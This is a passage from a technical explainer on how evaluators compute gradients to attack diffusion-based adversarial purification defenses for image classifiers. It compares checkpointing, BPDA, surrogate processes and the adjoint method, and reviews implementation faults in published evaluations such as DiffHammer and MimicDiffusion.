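With δ = 10⁻⁷ and 100 steps, the bound is about 0.0003 at q = 0.05, less than a tenth of one colour level. At q = 0.1 it is 0.034, more than the attack limit of 8/255. At q = 0.05 over 1,500 steps, it is too large to guarantee anything. These are worst cases, and real errors may grow much more slowly. Checkpointing avoids this error growth because each rerun starts from a saved state, so errors can't pass from one state to the next.

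### Steps that shrink the state

Steps that bring different images closer together are harder to reverse. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) describe this problem in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, where they tried to reverse the training of a neural network so they could differentiate through it and tune the training settings. Each training step multiplies a velocity by a decay factor below 1. The reverse step divides by the same factor, but this doesn't recover the last digits, which the computer lost to rounding during the multiplication. The errors grew exponentially, and the reversed run ended far from where training had started.

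Floating-point arithmetic only delays the loss until the next addition. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and a step computes 0.1x + 0.5. From x = 0.1234 it gets 0.01234 and then 0.51234, which it stores as 0.5123. Reversing the step gives 0.0123 and then 0.123, losing the final 4. Each further step loses another digit, and a 32-bit number has only about seven decimal digits, so seven such steps would erase nearly all information about the input.

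Gentler steps lose as much precision over a longer chain. Multiplying by 0.99 loses 0.0145 bits on average, which over 1,500 steps adds up to 22 of the 24 bits of precision in a 32-bit number. Maclaurin and colleagues solved this by storing the lost bits. For a decay factor of 0.9, their method takes 200 times less memory than storing the full numbers, but storage again grows with the number of steps. They also had to write the training procedure in integer arithmetic, and an attacker can't change the arithmetic of somebody else's defense.

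Purification is meant to shrink differences, since it should turn an attacked image and its clean original into nearly the same picture. The last step of DDPM is an extreme case. If that step removes noise of variance β, it computes

(x − √β · ε̂(x)) / √(1 − β)

where ε̂(x) is the network's noise estimate. This is the noise-jump formula solved for the clean image, so the output is simply the network's estimate of the clean image. A good denoiser gives nearly the same estimate for many differently noised copies of one photograph, and an inverse would have to tell them apart by their last few digits. Fixed-point iteration fails here as well. Changing the noise in the image by one unit changes the image by √β and should change a perfect estimate by one, so the estimate's Lipschitz constant is at least 1/√β. Multiplied by the factor √β in the formula, that makes q at least 1.

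Reversible solvers avoid this kind of collapse, but they are less stable as a result. A common test of a solver is whether its computed values decay to zero when the true solution does, as it does for r(x) = −x. McCallum and Foster point out that the leapfrog and reversible Heun methods fail this test at every step size. Zhuang and colleagues argue, in effect, that the test concerns infinitely long runs and that leapfrog works well on finite ones. McCallum and Foster's own version of Euler's method passes the test only if the decay per step is less than 1 − λ. They recommend λ between 0.99 and 0.999, which allows a decay of at most 1% per step. A lower λ allows faster decay, but the inverse divides by λ at every step, which magnifies errors. At λ = 0.99, that division alone would magnify an error 2.7 times over 100 steps and 3.5 million times over 1,500.

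These failures have occurred in practice. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two kinds of reversible block and measured the angle between the gradient computed from stored activations and the gradient computed from reconstructed ones. With additive coupling, the gradients stayed close. With affine coupling, which also multiplies half of the state by a computed factor, the angle grew rapidly until the reconstruction returned invalid numbers. A reversible image generator trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed CIFAR-10 images accurately, but its error was infinite for 37% of a set of texture photographs and for every image of pure noise. An attacker's images are unusual by design, so a reconstruction that works on ordinary test images would need checking on attacked images too.

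### What reversal would save

Even a perfect reversal would remove only the stored states, which for images are small compared with the computation graph that the software still has to build for a single step. Checkpointing can keep those states in main memory, so reversal would save almost no GPU memory.

The table compares the costs, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one unit.

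| Method | Kept besides one step graph | Passes per step | Gradient of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpointing, every state saved | T states | 3 | the defense |
| Fixed-point inversion, n rounds | one state and the noise or its seed | 3 + n | the defense, at reconstructed states |
| Asynchronous leapfrog | two arrays | 3 | a different solver |
| Reversible Heun | a few arrays and the noise or its seed | 4 | a different solver |
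| Reversible Euler, McCallum and Foster | two copies of the state | 6 | a different solver |

McCallum and Foster report that their reversible method ran at least 2.5 times faster than checkpointing with 22 times less memory. They tested it on an equation that describes the density of a white dwarf star, and compared it with recursive checkpointing, which saves few states and reruns many steps. Their baseline saved at most 44 states. Someone evaluating a purifier has enough memory to save every state, so each step needs only one rerun, and the reversible method would take about twice as long as checkpointing.

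Reversal would help if the chain were extremely long. For the Langevin defense, the stored states take up as much memory as one step's computation graph after about 8,000 steps, but 64 GB of main memory could hold five million states. In a chain that long, reconstruction errors would be a bigger problem than storage.

Large states are a better reason to reverse the steps instead of storing them. Maclaurin and colleagues consider a network whose parameters take about 1 GB and change tens of thousands of times during training, so storing every state is impractical. Zhuang and colleagues couldn't train their ImageNet neural ODE on four GPUs by saving states, because its states are layer activations for whole batches of images. They could train it with the leapfrog method, and it reached 70% accuracy, compared with 63% with the adjoint method. A defense that iterated on large internal activations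 instead of images would have the same memory problem. If its designer had made the iteration reversible, as *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) does for networks that repeat one layer until its output settles, an attacker could reverse the real defense and get its exact gradient, up to reconstruction error.

In today's purifiers, reversibility is most useful inside the denoising network, which uses nearly all the memory. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) describes partly reversible networks, where the software reconstructs the activations in the reversible parts and stores the rest. Such a denoiser would make the graph for each step smaller, so the attacker could process more noise draws at once. But the defender would need to have trained the denoiser that way. Checkpointing the network's layers takes about the same time and works on any denoiser.

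## What do the cheaper approximations compute instead?

Evaluators who couldn't fit the exact product of Jacobians on a GPU, or didn't want to wait for it, computed a different product. BPDA leaves the Jacobians out. The surrogate process multiplies fewer Jacobians, taken from a shorter version of the defense. The adjoint method uses all of them but evaluates them at images it recomputes by solving a differential equation backward.

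A purifier for images with only two pixels makes the differences easy to calculate. In each step, every pixel keeps 98% of its own value and takes on 1% of its neighbour's, so the Jacobian of every step is

J = [[0.98, 0.01], [0.01, 0.98]]

Let the purifier run for 100 steps, and let the classifier's gradient at the purified image be g = (1, −0.5). The loss then rises when the first purified pixel gets brighter and falls, half as fast, when the second one does. Multiplying the 100 Jacobians gives

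J¹⁰⁰ ≈ [[0.207, 0.159], [0.159, 0.207]]

A small increase in the second input pixel brightens the first purified pixel by 0.159 per unit and the second by 0.207, so the loss rises by 0.159 − 0.5 · 0.207 = 0.056 per unit. For the first input pixel, the loss rises by 0.207 − 0.5 · 0.159 = 0.127 per unit. The exact gradient is (0.127, 0.056), so an attacker should brighten both pixels to raise the loss. Someone attacking the classifier alone would darken the second pixel, but the purifier passes nearly as much of that pixel's change to the first as it keeps in the second.

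### BPDA: no purifier in the backward pass

BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass and differentiates a substitute on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues designed it for layers that have no useful derivative. The substitute must be a differentiable function whose output is close to the layer's. For purifiers, the usual substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats this as a special case of BPDA that assumes the defense's output stays close to its input.

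With the identity approximation, the attacker purifies the image with the real defense, computes g at the result, and uses g as the gradient for the attacked image. The purified image, the loss and g are all exact, but the gradient leaves out how a change in the purifier's input changes its output. The software builds no graph for the purification steps, so computing the gradient takes only as much memory as attacking the classifier alone, however long the chain is. The attacker also skips the backward pass through the purifier.

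For the two-pixel purifier, BPDA gives (1, −0.5), and the sign of the second entry is wrong. PGD uses only the signs, so following the exact gradient brightens both pixels by η and raises the loss by (0.127 + 0.056)η = 0.183η. Following BPDA darkens the second pixel instead, and the loss rises by (0.127 − 0.056)η = 0.071η, about 39% as much.

Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more rounds than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly off. Extra rounds help if the errors differ from round to round. In the two-pixel case the error is the same in every round, so the second pixel ends up at the wrong edge of its allowed range whether the attack runs for ten rounds or ten thousand.

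BPDA's signs also depend on the length of the chain. With 53 steps or fewer, both are right, because the purifier hasn't mixed the pixels enough to reverse the second sign. From 54 steps on, BPDA gets one of them wrong.

Even if the substitute's output is close to the layer's output, their derivatives may not be. Rounding a colour value to the nearest of 256 levels never moves it by more than half a level, yet the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. BPDA was designed for this case, where replacing the zero with the identity gives the attacker a usable direction. A purifier's output may also be close to its input, but its derivative is usually not zero. That derivative describes which input changes survive purification and how they appear in the output, and replacing it with the identity discards this information.

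Athalye and colleagues also tried using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, so the attack never ran the real layer. This was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against another defense.

### The surrogate process: fewer, larger steps

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, proposed an approximation that does replace the defense in both passes. It relies on a property of diffusion models. The network has learned to estimate the noise in an image at any noise level, so a sampler doesn't have to visit every level in turn. DDIM, a sampler that can run without fresh noise, first uses the estimate ε̂ to guess the clean image,

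x̂ = (x − √(1−c) · ε̂) / √c

and then mixes the same estimated noise back in at a lower level:

x′ = √c′ · x̂ + √(1−c′) · ε̂

Here c is the share of the image that survives at the current level, as in the noise jump at the start of DiffPure, and c′ is the share at the next level. The formulas don't require c and c′ to belong to neighbouring levels, so sampling can skip levels. The noisy version, which replaces part of ε̂ with fresh noise, can skip them too.

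To attack DiffPure on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim made the denoising steps five times as large, so 20 steps covered the range that the defense covers in 100. For GDMP, a guided purifier that cleans each image in four rounds of 36 steps, they used six steps per round, or 24 in total instead of 144. The attack runs this shorter purifier forward, stores all its step graphs and differentiates it by ordinary backpropagation. Memory and time both fall in proportion to the number of steps, to about a fifth for DiffPure.

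The resulting gradient uses the surrogate's own purified image and loss, so it is exact for the surrogate but only approximate for the defense. The evaluator runs the real defense only to test the finished attack. This kind of replacement failed against PixelDefend, but it has a better chance here because the surrogate uses the same network as the defense over the same range of noise.

In the two-pixel example, a step ten times as large makes ten times the change, so its Jacobian is [[0.8, 0.1], [0.1, 0.8]]. Ten such steps give a gradient of about (0.108, 0.066). The sizes are off by 15% to 18%, but both signs are right, so PGD makes the same move as it would with the exact gradient.

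A coarser surrogate can fail, however. With two steps, each 50 times as large as an original step, the Jacobian is [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]] and the gradient is (0.25, −0.125), which has the same wrong sign as BPDA. Three steps are enough to get both signs right in this example. Against DiffPure, the attack weakened gradually as the surrogate became coarser, with robust accuracy rising from 47% with 20 surrogate steps to 63% with four.

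Lee and Kim state that surrogate gradients differ from exact ones, but consider them usable when a few large steps can approximate the accumulated effect of many small ones. They also note that a surrogate can reduce the randomness that builds up over many denoising steps. This makes the attack's success harder to interpret, since a less noisy gradient is easier to follow even if it belongs to a slightly different purifier. They advise evaluators to differentiate the full defense where memory allows, and otherwise to use the surrogate rather than the adjoint method.

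### The adjoint method: a second differential equation

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to avoid storing DiffPure's step graphs. It starts from the differential equation that the denoising steps approximate. With s for time, running from 0 to S as the purifier works, and r(x) for the image's rate of change as before, the equation is

dx/ds = r(x)

(The rate also depends on s, which the notation leaves out.) Write R(x) for the Jacobian of r, and g(s) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time s. Over a short time h, the image moves from x to x + h · r(x). The Jacobian of that move is I + h · R(x), where I is the identity table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule,

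g(s) = g(s+h) · (I + h · R(x))

Subtracting g(s+h) from both sides, dividing by −h and letting h shrink to zero gives

dg/ds = −g · R(x)

This is a differential equation for the gradient itself. The attacker knows g at time S, where it is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and needs its value at time 0. R depends on the image, so the solver has to carry the image along. It solves the pair

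d(x, g)/ds = ( r(x), −g · R(x) )

from s = S back to s = 0, starting from the purified image and its gradient. Nie and colleagues call this the augmented equation.

DiffPure's equation also has a noise term, σ dw, and the solver has to reproduce the same noise in the backward pass. The gradient's equation has no noise term, because σ doesn't depend on the image.

Nie and colleagues print the gradient's half of their equation without a minus sign, which is probably a misprint, since the definitions in their proof imply one. Without the minus sign, 100 backward steps in the two-pixel example would give a gradient of roughly (15.1, −13.7).

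The solver keeps only the current image, the current gradient, the noise or its seed, and the computation graph for one step, so GPU memory use doesn't grow with the length of the chain. It saves no computation over checkpointing, because each backward step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

#### Where the equation and the steps part company

Suppose the defense takes Euler steps of size h and the adjoint solver does the same in the opposite direction. The solver moves the image and the gradient backward by

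x̃(t) = x̃(t+1) − h · r(x̃(t+1))
g̃(t) = g̃(t+1) · (I + h · R(x̃(t+1)))

where the tilde marks values that the solver recomputes. The exact backward sweep computes

g(t) = g(t+1) · (I + h · R(x(t)))

The two gradient formulas differ only in the image at which they evaluate R. The exact sweep uses the step's input image, while the adjoint solver uses its own reconstruction of the step's output image.

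In the two-pixel purifier this doesn't matter, because R is the same for every image. The adjoint solver multiplies the same 100 tables as the exact sweep and gets the same answer. Even a solver with infinitely small steps gives (0.129, 0.055).

| Method, two-pixel purifier | Gradient | Rise in loss after a PGD step of η |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 100 steps | (0.127, 0.056) | 0.183η |
| BPDA with the identity | (1, −0.5) | 0.071η |
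| Surrogate, 10 steps | (0.108, 0.066) | 0.183η |
| Surrogate, 2 steps | (0.25, −0.125) | 0.071η |
| Adjoint, 100 steps | (0.127, 0.056) | 0.183η |

If the adjoint method fails on a real purifier, the cause must be something this linear example lacks. A neural network's Jacobian changes from image to image, so an error in the reconstructed image causes an error in the gradient. Errors in the reconstruction tend to grow, because running a purifier backward magnifies differences. In the two-pixel purifier, an error in the final image can grow about twentyfold during the backward run, and the gradient is unaffected only because R is constant.

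The adjoint solver can return a gradient with the wrong sign even for a purifier with one pixel. Let r(x) = −x², and let the defense take a single step with h = 1, so that its output is x − x². An input of 0.8 gives 0.16, and a brighter input of 0.9 gives a darker output of 0.09. The exact derivative at 0.8 is correctly negative, 1 − 2 · 0.8 = −0.6. The adjoint solver starts from the output, 0.16, and computes 1 − 2 · 0.16 = 0.68. It also reconstructs the input as 0.19 instead of 0.8.

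A more accurate backward solver wouldn't help. Solving the equation perfectly from 0.16 back to the start gives a derivative of 0.71, which is correct for the smooth path that ends at 0.16. The defense didn't follow that path because its single step was too coarse. If the defense took ten steps of 0.1 instead, the exact derivative would be 0.28 and the adjoint solver, also with ten steps, would give 0.32. The adjoint method is therefore accurate only when numerical errors are small in both the defender's forward run and the attacker's backward run, and the attacker can't control the forward run.

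Which case applies depends on h multiplied by how steeply r changes with the image, not on h alone. DiffPure takes a hundred small steps in time, which looks much more like the second case, but in the last step of a DDPM sampler the product is at least 1, for the same reason that the step is so hard to invert.

#### What Lee and Kim tested

Nie and colleagues expected the adjoint gradient to match the true one closely if the solver's numerical error was small. Lee and Kim accept that the method is exact in theory but object that its accuracy in practice depends on the solver. They cite earlier work by Zhuang and others that reported trouble with solvers in some cases.

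The clearest comparison uses a variant of DiffPure that adds no noise during denoising. It takes only ten steps, so plain backpropagation is feasible and gives the exact gradient of the real defense to compare with the adjoint gradient at the same step size. PGD left 36% of the images correctly classified with the exact gradient and 70% with the adjoint gradient. A four-step surrogate did almost as well as the exact gradient. The initial noise jump was still random, but the denoising steps were not, so randomness in those steps can't explain the gap.

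These results measure how well the attacks worked. They don't separate the possible causes, which include errors in the reconstructed images, steps too coarse to follow the equation, and a fault in the solver's code. The comparison is less direct for DiffPure itself, because Lee and Kim had to use the surrogate instead of the exact gradient. The surrogate attack was again much stronger than the adjoint attack.

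### Implicit differentiation for defenses that settle

Some defenses repeat a step until the result stops changing. For these there is a way to get the gradient without going back through the iterations. Suppose the incoming image a enters every step, and the defense ends at a fixed point, a state x* with

x* = D(x*, a)

Let P be the Jacobian of D with respect to the state and Q its Jacobian with respect to a, both taken at x*. Changing a slightly changes x* by an amount that has to satisfy the same equation, which gives

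∂L/∂a = g · (I − P)⁻¹ · Q

The software finds u = g · (I − P)⁻¹ without inverting a matrix. It repeats u ← g + u · P until u settles, then multiplies u by Q. This works when the step shrinks differences near x*. Every repetition uses the same step graph, the one at x*, so memory doesn't depend on how many iterations the defense ran.

The implicit derivative is exact only if the defense has converged. For example, iterating D(x, a) = 0.5x + 0.5a from x = 0 converges to x* = a, so the implicit derivative is 1. A defense that stops after three iterations returns 0.875a, so its true derivative is 0.875. With one pixel, this error only rescales the gradient, which is harmless. But with many pixels, some combinations converge more slowly than others, and the error can change the signs of the gradient's entries.

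The error from implicit differentiation is much worse when the image serves only as the starting point. The two-pixel purifier would eventually fade every image to (0, 0), so its fixed point doesn't depend on the input and implicit differentiation gives a gradient of zero. The exact gradient after 100 steps is (0.127, 0.056). Implicit differentiation doesn't suit DiffPure or the Langevin defense either, because both add fresh noise at each step and never settle to a fixed point.

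The closest case Lee and Kim tested is SODEF, a defense built around a differential equation whose solutions converge to stable points. Its designers had attacked it with adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim instead backpropagated through the solver's steps, without relying on convergence, and this made the attack stronger.

### What recent defense papers ran

Approximate gradients remain common in papers that propose new purifiers. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) changed the noise process and tuned how much fresh noise the denoising adds. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a second network to set how much noise each image gets. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) removed the randomness and moved each image towards a nearby one that a denoiser reconstructs well.

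| Defense | Attacks on a shortened purifier | BPDA attacks | Attacks with no gradient for the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purify++ | none | BPDA with EOT | two black-box attacks; PGD and AutoAttack on the classifier alone |
| Sample-specific noise | PGD with EOT, AutoAttack, DiffAttack, Diff-PGD | BPDA with EOT | none |
| PurSAMERE | none | BPDA with 20 and 200 rounds | PGD on the classifier alone |

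AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and Diff-PGD is a variant of PGD. None of the three evaluations used the exact gradient of the full defense.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that passing an image through a network many times might obfuscate the gradients, so they used BPDA. They dismissed the unrolled gradient without testing it. They could probably have tested it, because in one of their configurations the purifier calls its network only 16 times, fewer than in the 20-step surrogate that Lee and Kim differentiated by ordinary backpropagation in the same year.

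Sun and colleagues call an exact gradient for DiffPure "impossible" because each attack round needs 100 network calls, and they say all their experiments took gradients from a surrogate. On CIFAR-10 the surrogate followed Lee and Kim in taking steps five times as large. On ImageNet they could make at most ten network calls per attack round, for a defense that makes 150. They also ran BPDA, a weaker attack that left DiffPure's accuracy at 82%, compared with 48% for the surrogate attack.

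Another of Sun and colleagues' attacks is called DiffAttack, but they credit it to Chen and colleagues. Kang and colleagues had published a different attack under the same name in 2023, which computed exact gradients by checkpointing. Exact gradients were therefore possible by 2025, though slow to compute. Kassis and colleagues' timings suggest that an attack round with 20 draws takes about 20 seconds per image on an A100 GPU. At that rate, 200 rounds on 512 images would take 24 days on one GPU, or six days on the four GPUs that Sun and colleagues had. They tested several defenses and repeated each test three times, so the full set of experiments would have taken months. They could still have checked how far to trust the surrogate by running a single exact test on fewer images.

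Clipping, projection and iterative optimization can all be differentiated, although Hoang and colleagues justify BPDA by saying that these operations make their purifier "not readily differentiable". Clipping has a derivative of one inside the allowed range and zero outside it, and projecting an image back into a ball also has a simple derivative. Iterative optimization can be differentiated like any other chain of steps, though each step itself contains a gradient, as in the Langevin defense.

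The amount of computation doesn't look prohibitive either. The purifier takes 232 steps, and each step computes two gradients averaged over four noise samples, or 1,856 network gradients per purification. The defense is deterministic, so the attacker needs no EOT. By comparison, attacking the Langevin defense with 20 draws takes 30,000 steps per round, though through a smaller network. Checkpointing would have to save the image and the optimizer's two running averages at every step, or less than 10 MB in total for a CIFAR-10 image. The graph of one step might be large, but the software could save memory by processing the noise samples one at a time.

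The identity is also a questionable substitute for this purifier. In the most robust setting, Hoang and colleagues let the purifier move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3. An attacker who changes every colour value by the maximum 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 1.74. The purifier's output can therefore be farther from its input than any attacked image is from its original.

They acknowledge that their gradient is approximate and respond by running more rounds. Accuracy was 69% after 20 rounds and 68% after 200, although the longer attack covered only 1,000 of the test images. A robust defense would produce that plateau, but so would an attack that repeats the same wrong signs in every round. Fixing the noise and giving the attacker the seeds removed one source of doubt, because the result doesn't depend on averaging over random draws. The gradient remains the main open question,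 and computing it exactly for even a few dozen images would help to answer it.

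## Why can a checkpointed gradient still be wrong?

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the rerun repeats the original step and the software differentiates everything in that step that depends on the image. Code can break either condition without crashing or printing a warning. PGD still gets a gradient sign for every colour value and the attack still finishes, but the defense's measured robust accuracy is higher than it would be with the exact gradient.

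Kassis and colleagues say they found problems in every earlier checkpointing implementation for diffusion purifiers. They wrote their own gradient code, DiffGrad, as part of their DiffBreak toolkit, and measured how far each problem moved the gradient. Their main measure is the relative error

e = ‖w − g‖ / ‖g‖

where g is the correct gradient and w the faulty one. (They also complain that earlier attacks averaged too few noise draws, but that affects the average and not the correctness of each gradient.)

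A relative error of 100% doesn't determine the direction of the faulty gradient, although it has been taken to mean that the gradient is nearly at right angles to the correct one. If the correct gradient is (3, 4), then (0, 0) and (6, 8) both have a relative error of 100%. PGD gets no direction from (0, 0), but it takes the same step with (6, 8) as with the correct gradient. A faulty gradient of the same length as the correct one and at a right angle to it would have an error of 141%. A large error proves that the code is wrong, but the harm to the attack has to be measured separately.

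### Reruns at slightly different times

A denoising network takes a time along with the image, which indicates how noisy the image is. Some purifiers use torchsde, a PyTorch library that solves differential equations with noise, to keep track of this time. It converts the starting time into a PyTorch tensor, usually a 32-bit number, and repeatedly subtracts the step size. Checkpointing code that reruns the steps may instead keep the time as an ordinary Python number, which has more digits. The two calculations round differently, so the rerun passes the network a slightly different time.

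Kassis and colleagues tested the effect on one CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure, using the same noise with and without the fault. They increased the diffusion time from 0.005 to 0.1, or from 5 to 100 denoising steps. The relative error was above 90% at diffusion times of 0.03 and longer, and reached about 100% at 0.1, DiffPure's normal setting for CIFAR-10.

It is surprising that rounding could do so much damage. A 32-bit number near 0.1 is accurate to about four billionths, so even if all hundred roundings went the same way, the time would be off by less than a millionth, and one denoising step covers a thousandth. A shift that small would hardly affect a network that responds smoothly to the time. Kassis and colleagues don't explain how the resulting error gets so large. Perhaps some code converts the time to a whole-numbered noise level, so that 0.0969999 gives level 96 and 0.0970001 gives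 level 97. Or a loop that runs until the time reaches zero might take one step too many.

They say only that several earlier attacks "likely" relied on this library, and they measured the error in their own code with the correction switched off. The experiment shows how the fault can affect a gradient, but not which published attacks had it.

### Convolutions that change between passes

CuDNN, the Nvidia library that runs convolutions on the GPU, has several ways of computing the same convolution and may use a different one when a step runs again, which changes the last digits of the result. With all other faults corrected, Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of 7.28 × 10⁻⁵ over DiffPure's 100 steps. Once they forced the library to use the same method every time, the error was exactly zero.

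A tiny error can still flip a gradient entry's sign where the gradient is small, but the harm is limited. A sign can flip only where the error is at least as large as the entry, so the flipped entries together have at most 7.28 × 10⁻⁵ of the gradient's length. For a CIFAR-10 image, their absolute values sum to at most √3072, or about 55, times their length, so they contribute at most 0.4% of the loss increase that a small PGD step would produce. Flipping their signs turns that contribution into an equal decrease, so the step loses at most 0.8% of its effect. These sign flips can't explain a gap of many points in robust accuracy.

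### Large backward steps from small-step states

In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues proposed an attack that concentrates on noise draws for which the same change to the image fools the classifier. They write in one appendix that they used Lee and Kim's surrogate process for efficiency, with larger steps in the attack than in the defense, and in another that they obtained accurate gradients by saving intermediate states and rebuilding the computation graph, as Kang and colleagues had done.

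Kassis and colleagues read the published code in May 2025 and concluded that it mixed the two methods. The forward run used the defense's small steps and saved the states. The backward sweep then rebuilt the graph with larger steps, starting from those saved states. A proper surrogate takes the larger steps in both the forward and backward passes.

Suppose the one-pixel purifier with r(x) = −x² takes four steps of 0.25 from an input of 0.8. Its states before the output are 0.8, 0.64, 0.538 and 0.465, and its exact derivative is 0.229. A surrogate that takes two steps of 0.5 passes through 0.8 and 0.48, and its exact derivative is 0.104. The mixture differentiates steps of 0.5 at 0.8 and 0.538, two states saved from the four-step run, and gets 0.092, which isn't the derivative of either process.

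For a real purifier, Kassis and colleagues found that the error grew with the ratio of the backward step size to the forward step size and soon levelled off. The relative error was about 1 at a ratio of two, with the step sizes they attribute to DiffHammer (0.01 forward and 0.02 backward). Wang and colleagues give smaller steps with the same ratio for CIFAR-10, 0.005 for the defense and 0.01 for the attack. Kassis and colleagues don't say whether the two gradients in this test shared the same noise, although they specify this for the rounding test. If the noise differed, ordinary variation between draws accounts for part of the error.

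The shortcut was probably unnecessary for DiffPure. The defense that Wang and colleagues attacked had only 20 steps of 0.005 each, the same number of steps as the surrogate that Lee and Kim differentiated by ordinary backpropagation.

### How much weaker was the attack?

Kassis and colleagues reran the attacks from Wang and colleagues' DiffHammer paper with their own gradients. Both groups used CIFAR-10, a perturbation limit of 8/255, the same classifier architecture and ten purifications per evaluation. The table gives worst-case robustness, which counts an attack as successful if the classifier mislabels at least one of the purified copies. "Full gradient" means an ordinary attack that differentiates through the purifier. Wang and colleagues used PGD for this attack, and Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack.

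| Attack | DiffPure, Wang and colleagues | DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues | GDMP, Wang and colleagues | GDMP, Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 36.72% | 32.81% | 51.95% | 27.73% |
| Full gradient | 31.05% | 17.19% | 36.91% | 7.03% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 37.70% | 3.91% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 27.54% | 7.81% |

The DiffBreak paper swaps two of the older figures, giving Wang and colleagues' full-gradient attack 36.91% on DiffPure and 31.05% on GDMP. This looks like a mistake, since the DiffAttack and DiffHammer figures it copies match the original. The swap changes how the attack compares with the plain BPDA attack that Kassis and colleagues ran, which left 32.81% on DiffPure. At 36.91%, the supposedly exact gradient would be a weaker attack than BPDA, but at the original 31.05% it was slightly stronger.

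On GDMP, the faulty gradient does give a weaker attack than that crude approximation, leaving 36.91% of the images correctly classified compared with 27.73%. But Wang and colleagues' own BPDA attack left 51.95%, so the full gradient was clearly better in their experiments.

The BPDA results help separate the effect of the gradient code from that of other differences between the two groups' experiments. BPDA doesn't differentiate the purifier, so none of the faults in this section can affect it, yet the groups' BPDA results differ by 4 points on DiffPure and 24 on GDMP. Their set-ups differed. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps instead of 100 for DiffPure, and 12 steps per round instead of 36 for GDMP. They also ran up to 150 attack rounds on 512 images, while Kassis and colleagues ran up to 100 on 256. The groups' full-gradient results differ by 14 points on DiffPure and 30 on GDMP. The gradient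 code therefore probably caused most of the DiffPure gap, while much of the GDMP gap may have come from the set-up.

Kassis and colleagues argue that incorrect gradients also led Wang and colleagues to the wrong conclusion about attack design, because an ordinary attack with correct gradients needs no special treatment of the noise draws. The GDMP results fit this, since DiffHammer's 9-point lead over the full-gradient attack disappears with correct gradients. On DiffPure, the lead only falls from 8 points to 7. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences in worst-case robustness to random variation, but 7 points is 18 of their 256 images, which is a lot to attribute to chance.

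### Guidance that the software treats as a constant

Each step of a guided purifier depends directly on the incoming image a as well as on the previous state, so a backward sweep that follows only the chain of states misses part of the gradient. The guidance is also often itself a gradient. At each step, for example, GDMP subtracts a multiple of the gradient of C, the distance between the current state and a noised copy of a, so differentiating the step requires second derivatives of C.

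When a defense computes its guidance as a gradient, PyTorch by default returns that gradient without recording how it depends on the inputs. The backward sweep then treats the guidance as a constant, so the resulting gradient omits that dependence.

A purifier with one pixel is enough to see the consequences. Let each denoising step multiply the state by 0.9, let C be ½(x − a)², whose gradient is x − a, and let the step subtract half of that gradient:

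x′ = 0.9x − 0.5(x − a) = 0.4x + 0.5a

Suppose each step replaces x with 0.9x − 0.5(x − a), where the second term is the guidance. Starting from x = a, two steps give 0.9a and then 0.86a, so the exact derivative with respect to a is 0.86. If the software treats the guidance as a constant, it multiplies only the two factors of 0.9 and gets 0.81. If it includes the second derivatives but omits the guidance's direct dependence on a, it gets 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16.

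Treating the guidance as a constant causes a larger error in a longer chain. After 36 steps, the length of one GDMP round, the exact derivative is 0.83 and the faulty one is 0.02. The faulty derivative can also be too large. If the denoiser multiplies the state by 1.1 instead, the exact derivative after 36 steps is 1.25 and the faulty one is 31. The guidance keeps pulling the state back towards the image, and the faulty sweep omits this effect.

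Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on one CIFAR-10 image with GDMP, again using the same noise for both gradients. At a diffusion time of 0.036, the defense's own setting, the relative error was above 10,000. The faulty gradient must therefore have been about ten thousand times longer than the correct one, as in the second version of the example.

They call such a gradient "essentially meaningless" for an attack and say that no earlier method had included the guidance. These claims are hard to reconcile with Lee and Kim's result. When the finished attack image was purified once, GDMP had 24.53% robust accuracy under their surrogate attack and 19.53% under DiffGrad. Either ordinary backpropagation through the surrogate included the guidance, or a gradient without it still had many correct signs.

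#### MimicDiffusion

An attack on MimicDiffusion, a purifier that Kaiyu Song and colleagues published in 2024, fails if its gradient leaves out the guidance. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. In the one-pixel example, it starts from a noise value z instead of a. Two steps give 0.16z + 0.7a, so the exact derivative with respect to a is 0.7. If the software treats the guidance as a constant, nothing connects the output to the image and the computed derivative is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the image where it started.

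The MimicDiffusion paper claimed 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one classifier and 92.26% with a larger one. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation lacked the second derivatives, so its gradients were never meaningful. They ran AutoAttack on both versions, averaging each gradient over 128 noise draws and testing each image on 128 purifications.

| Classifier | Claimed | Worst-case robustness | Majority-vote robustness |
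|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.67% | 2.73% | 25.78% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.26% | 4.3% | 27.73% |

In the worst-case column, the smaller classifier still classified 7 of the 256 test images correctly. With majority voting, the defense classifies all the purified copies and returns the most common label, which makes it harder to fool. In Kassis and colleagues' tests on DiffPure and GDMP, voting gave higher accuracy than a single purification, so a harsher test is unlikely to explain the fall from about 93% to 26%.

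The MimicDiffusion gradient was wrong because the step graphs never recorded the dependence on the image. A GPU large enough to hold every step graph would have produced the same gradient. The fix is to record the guidance computation, as DiffGrad does, and to sum the gradient contributions from the direct routes.

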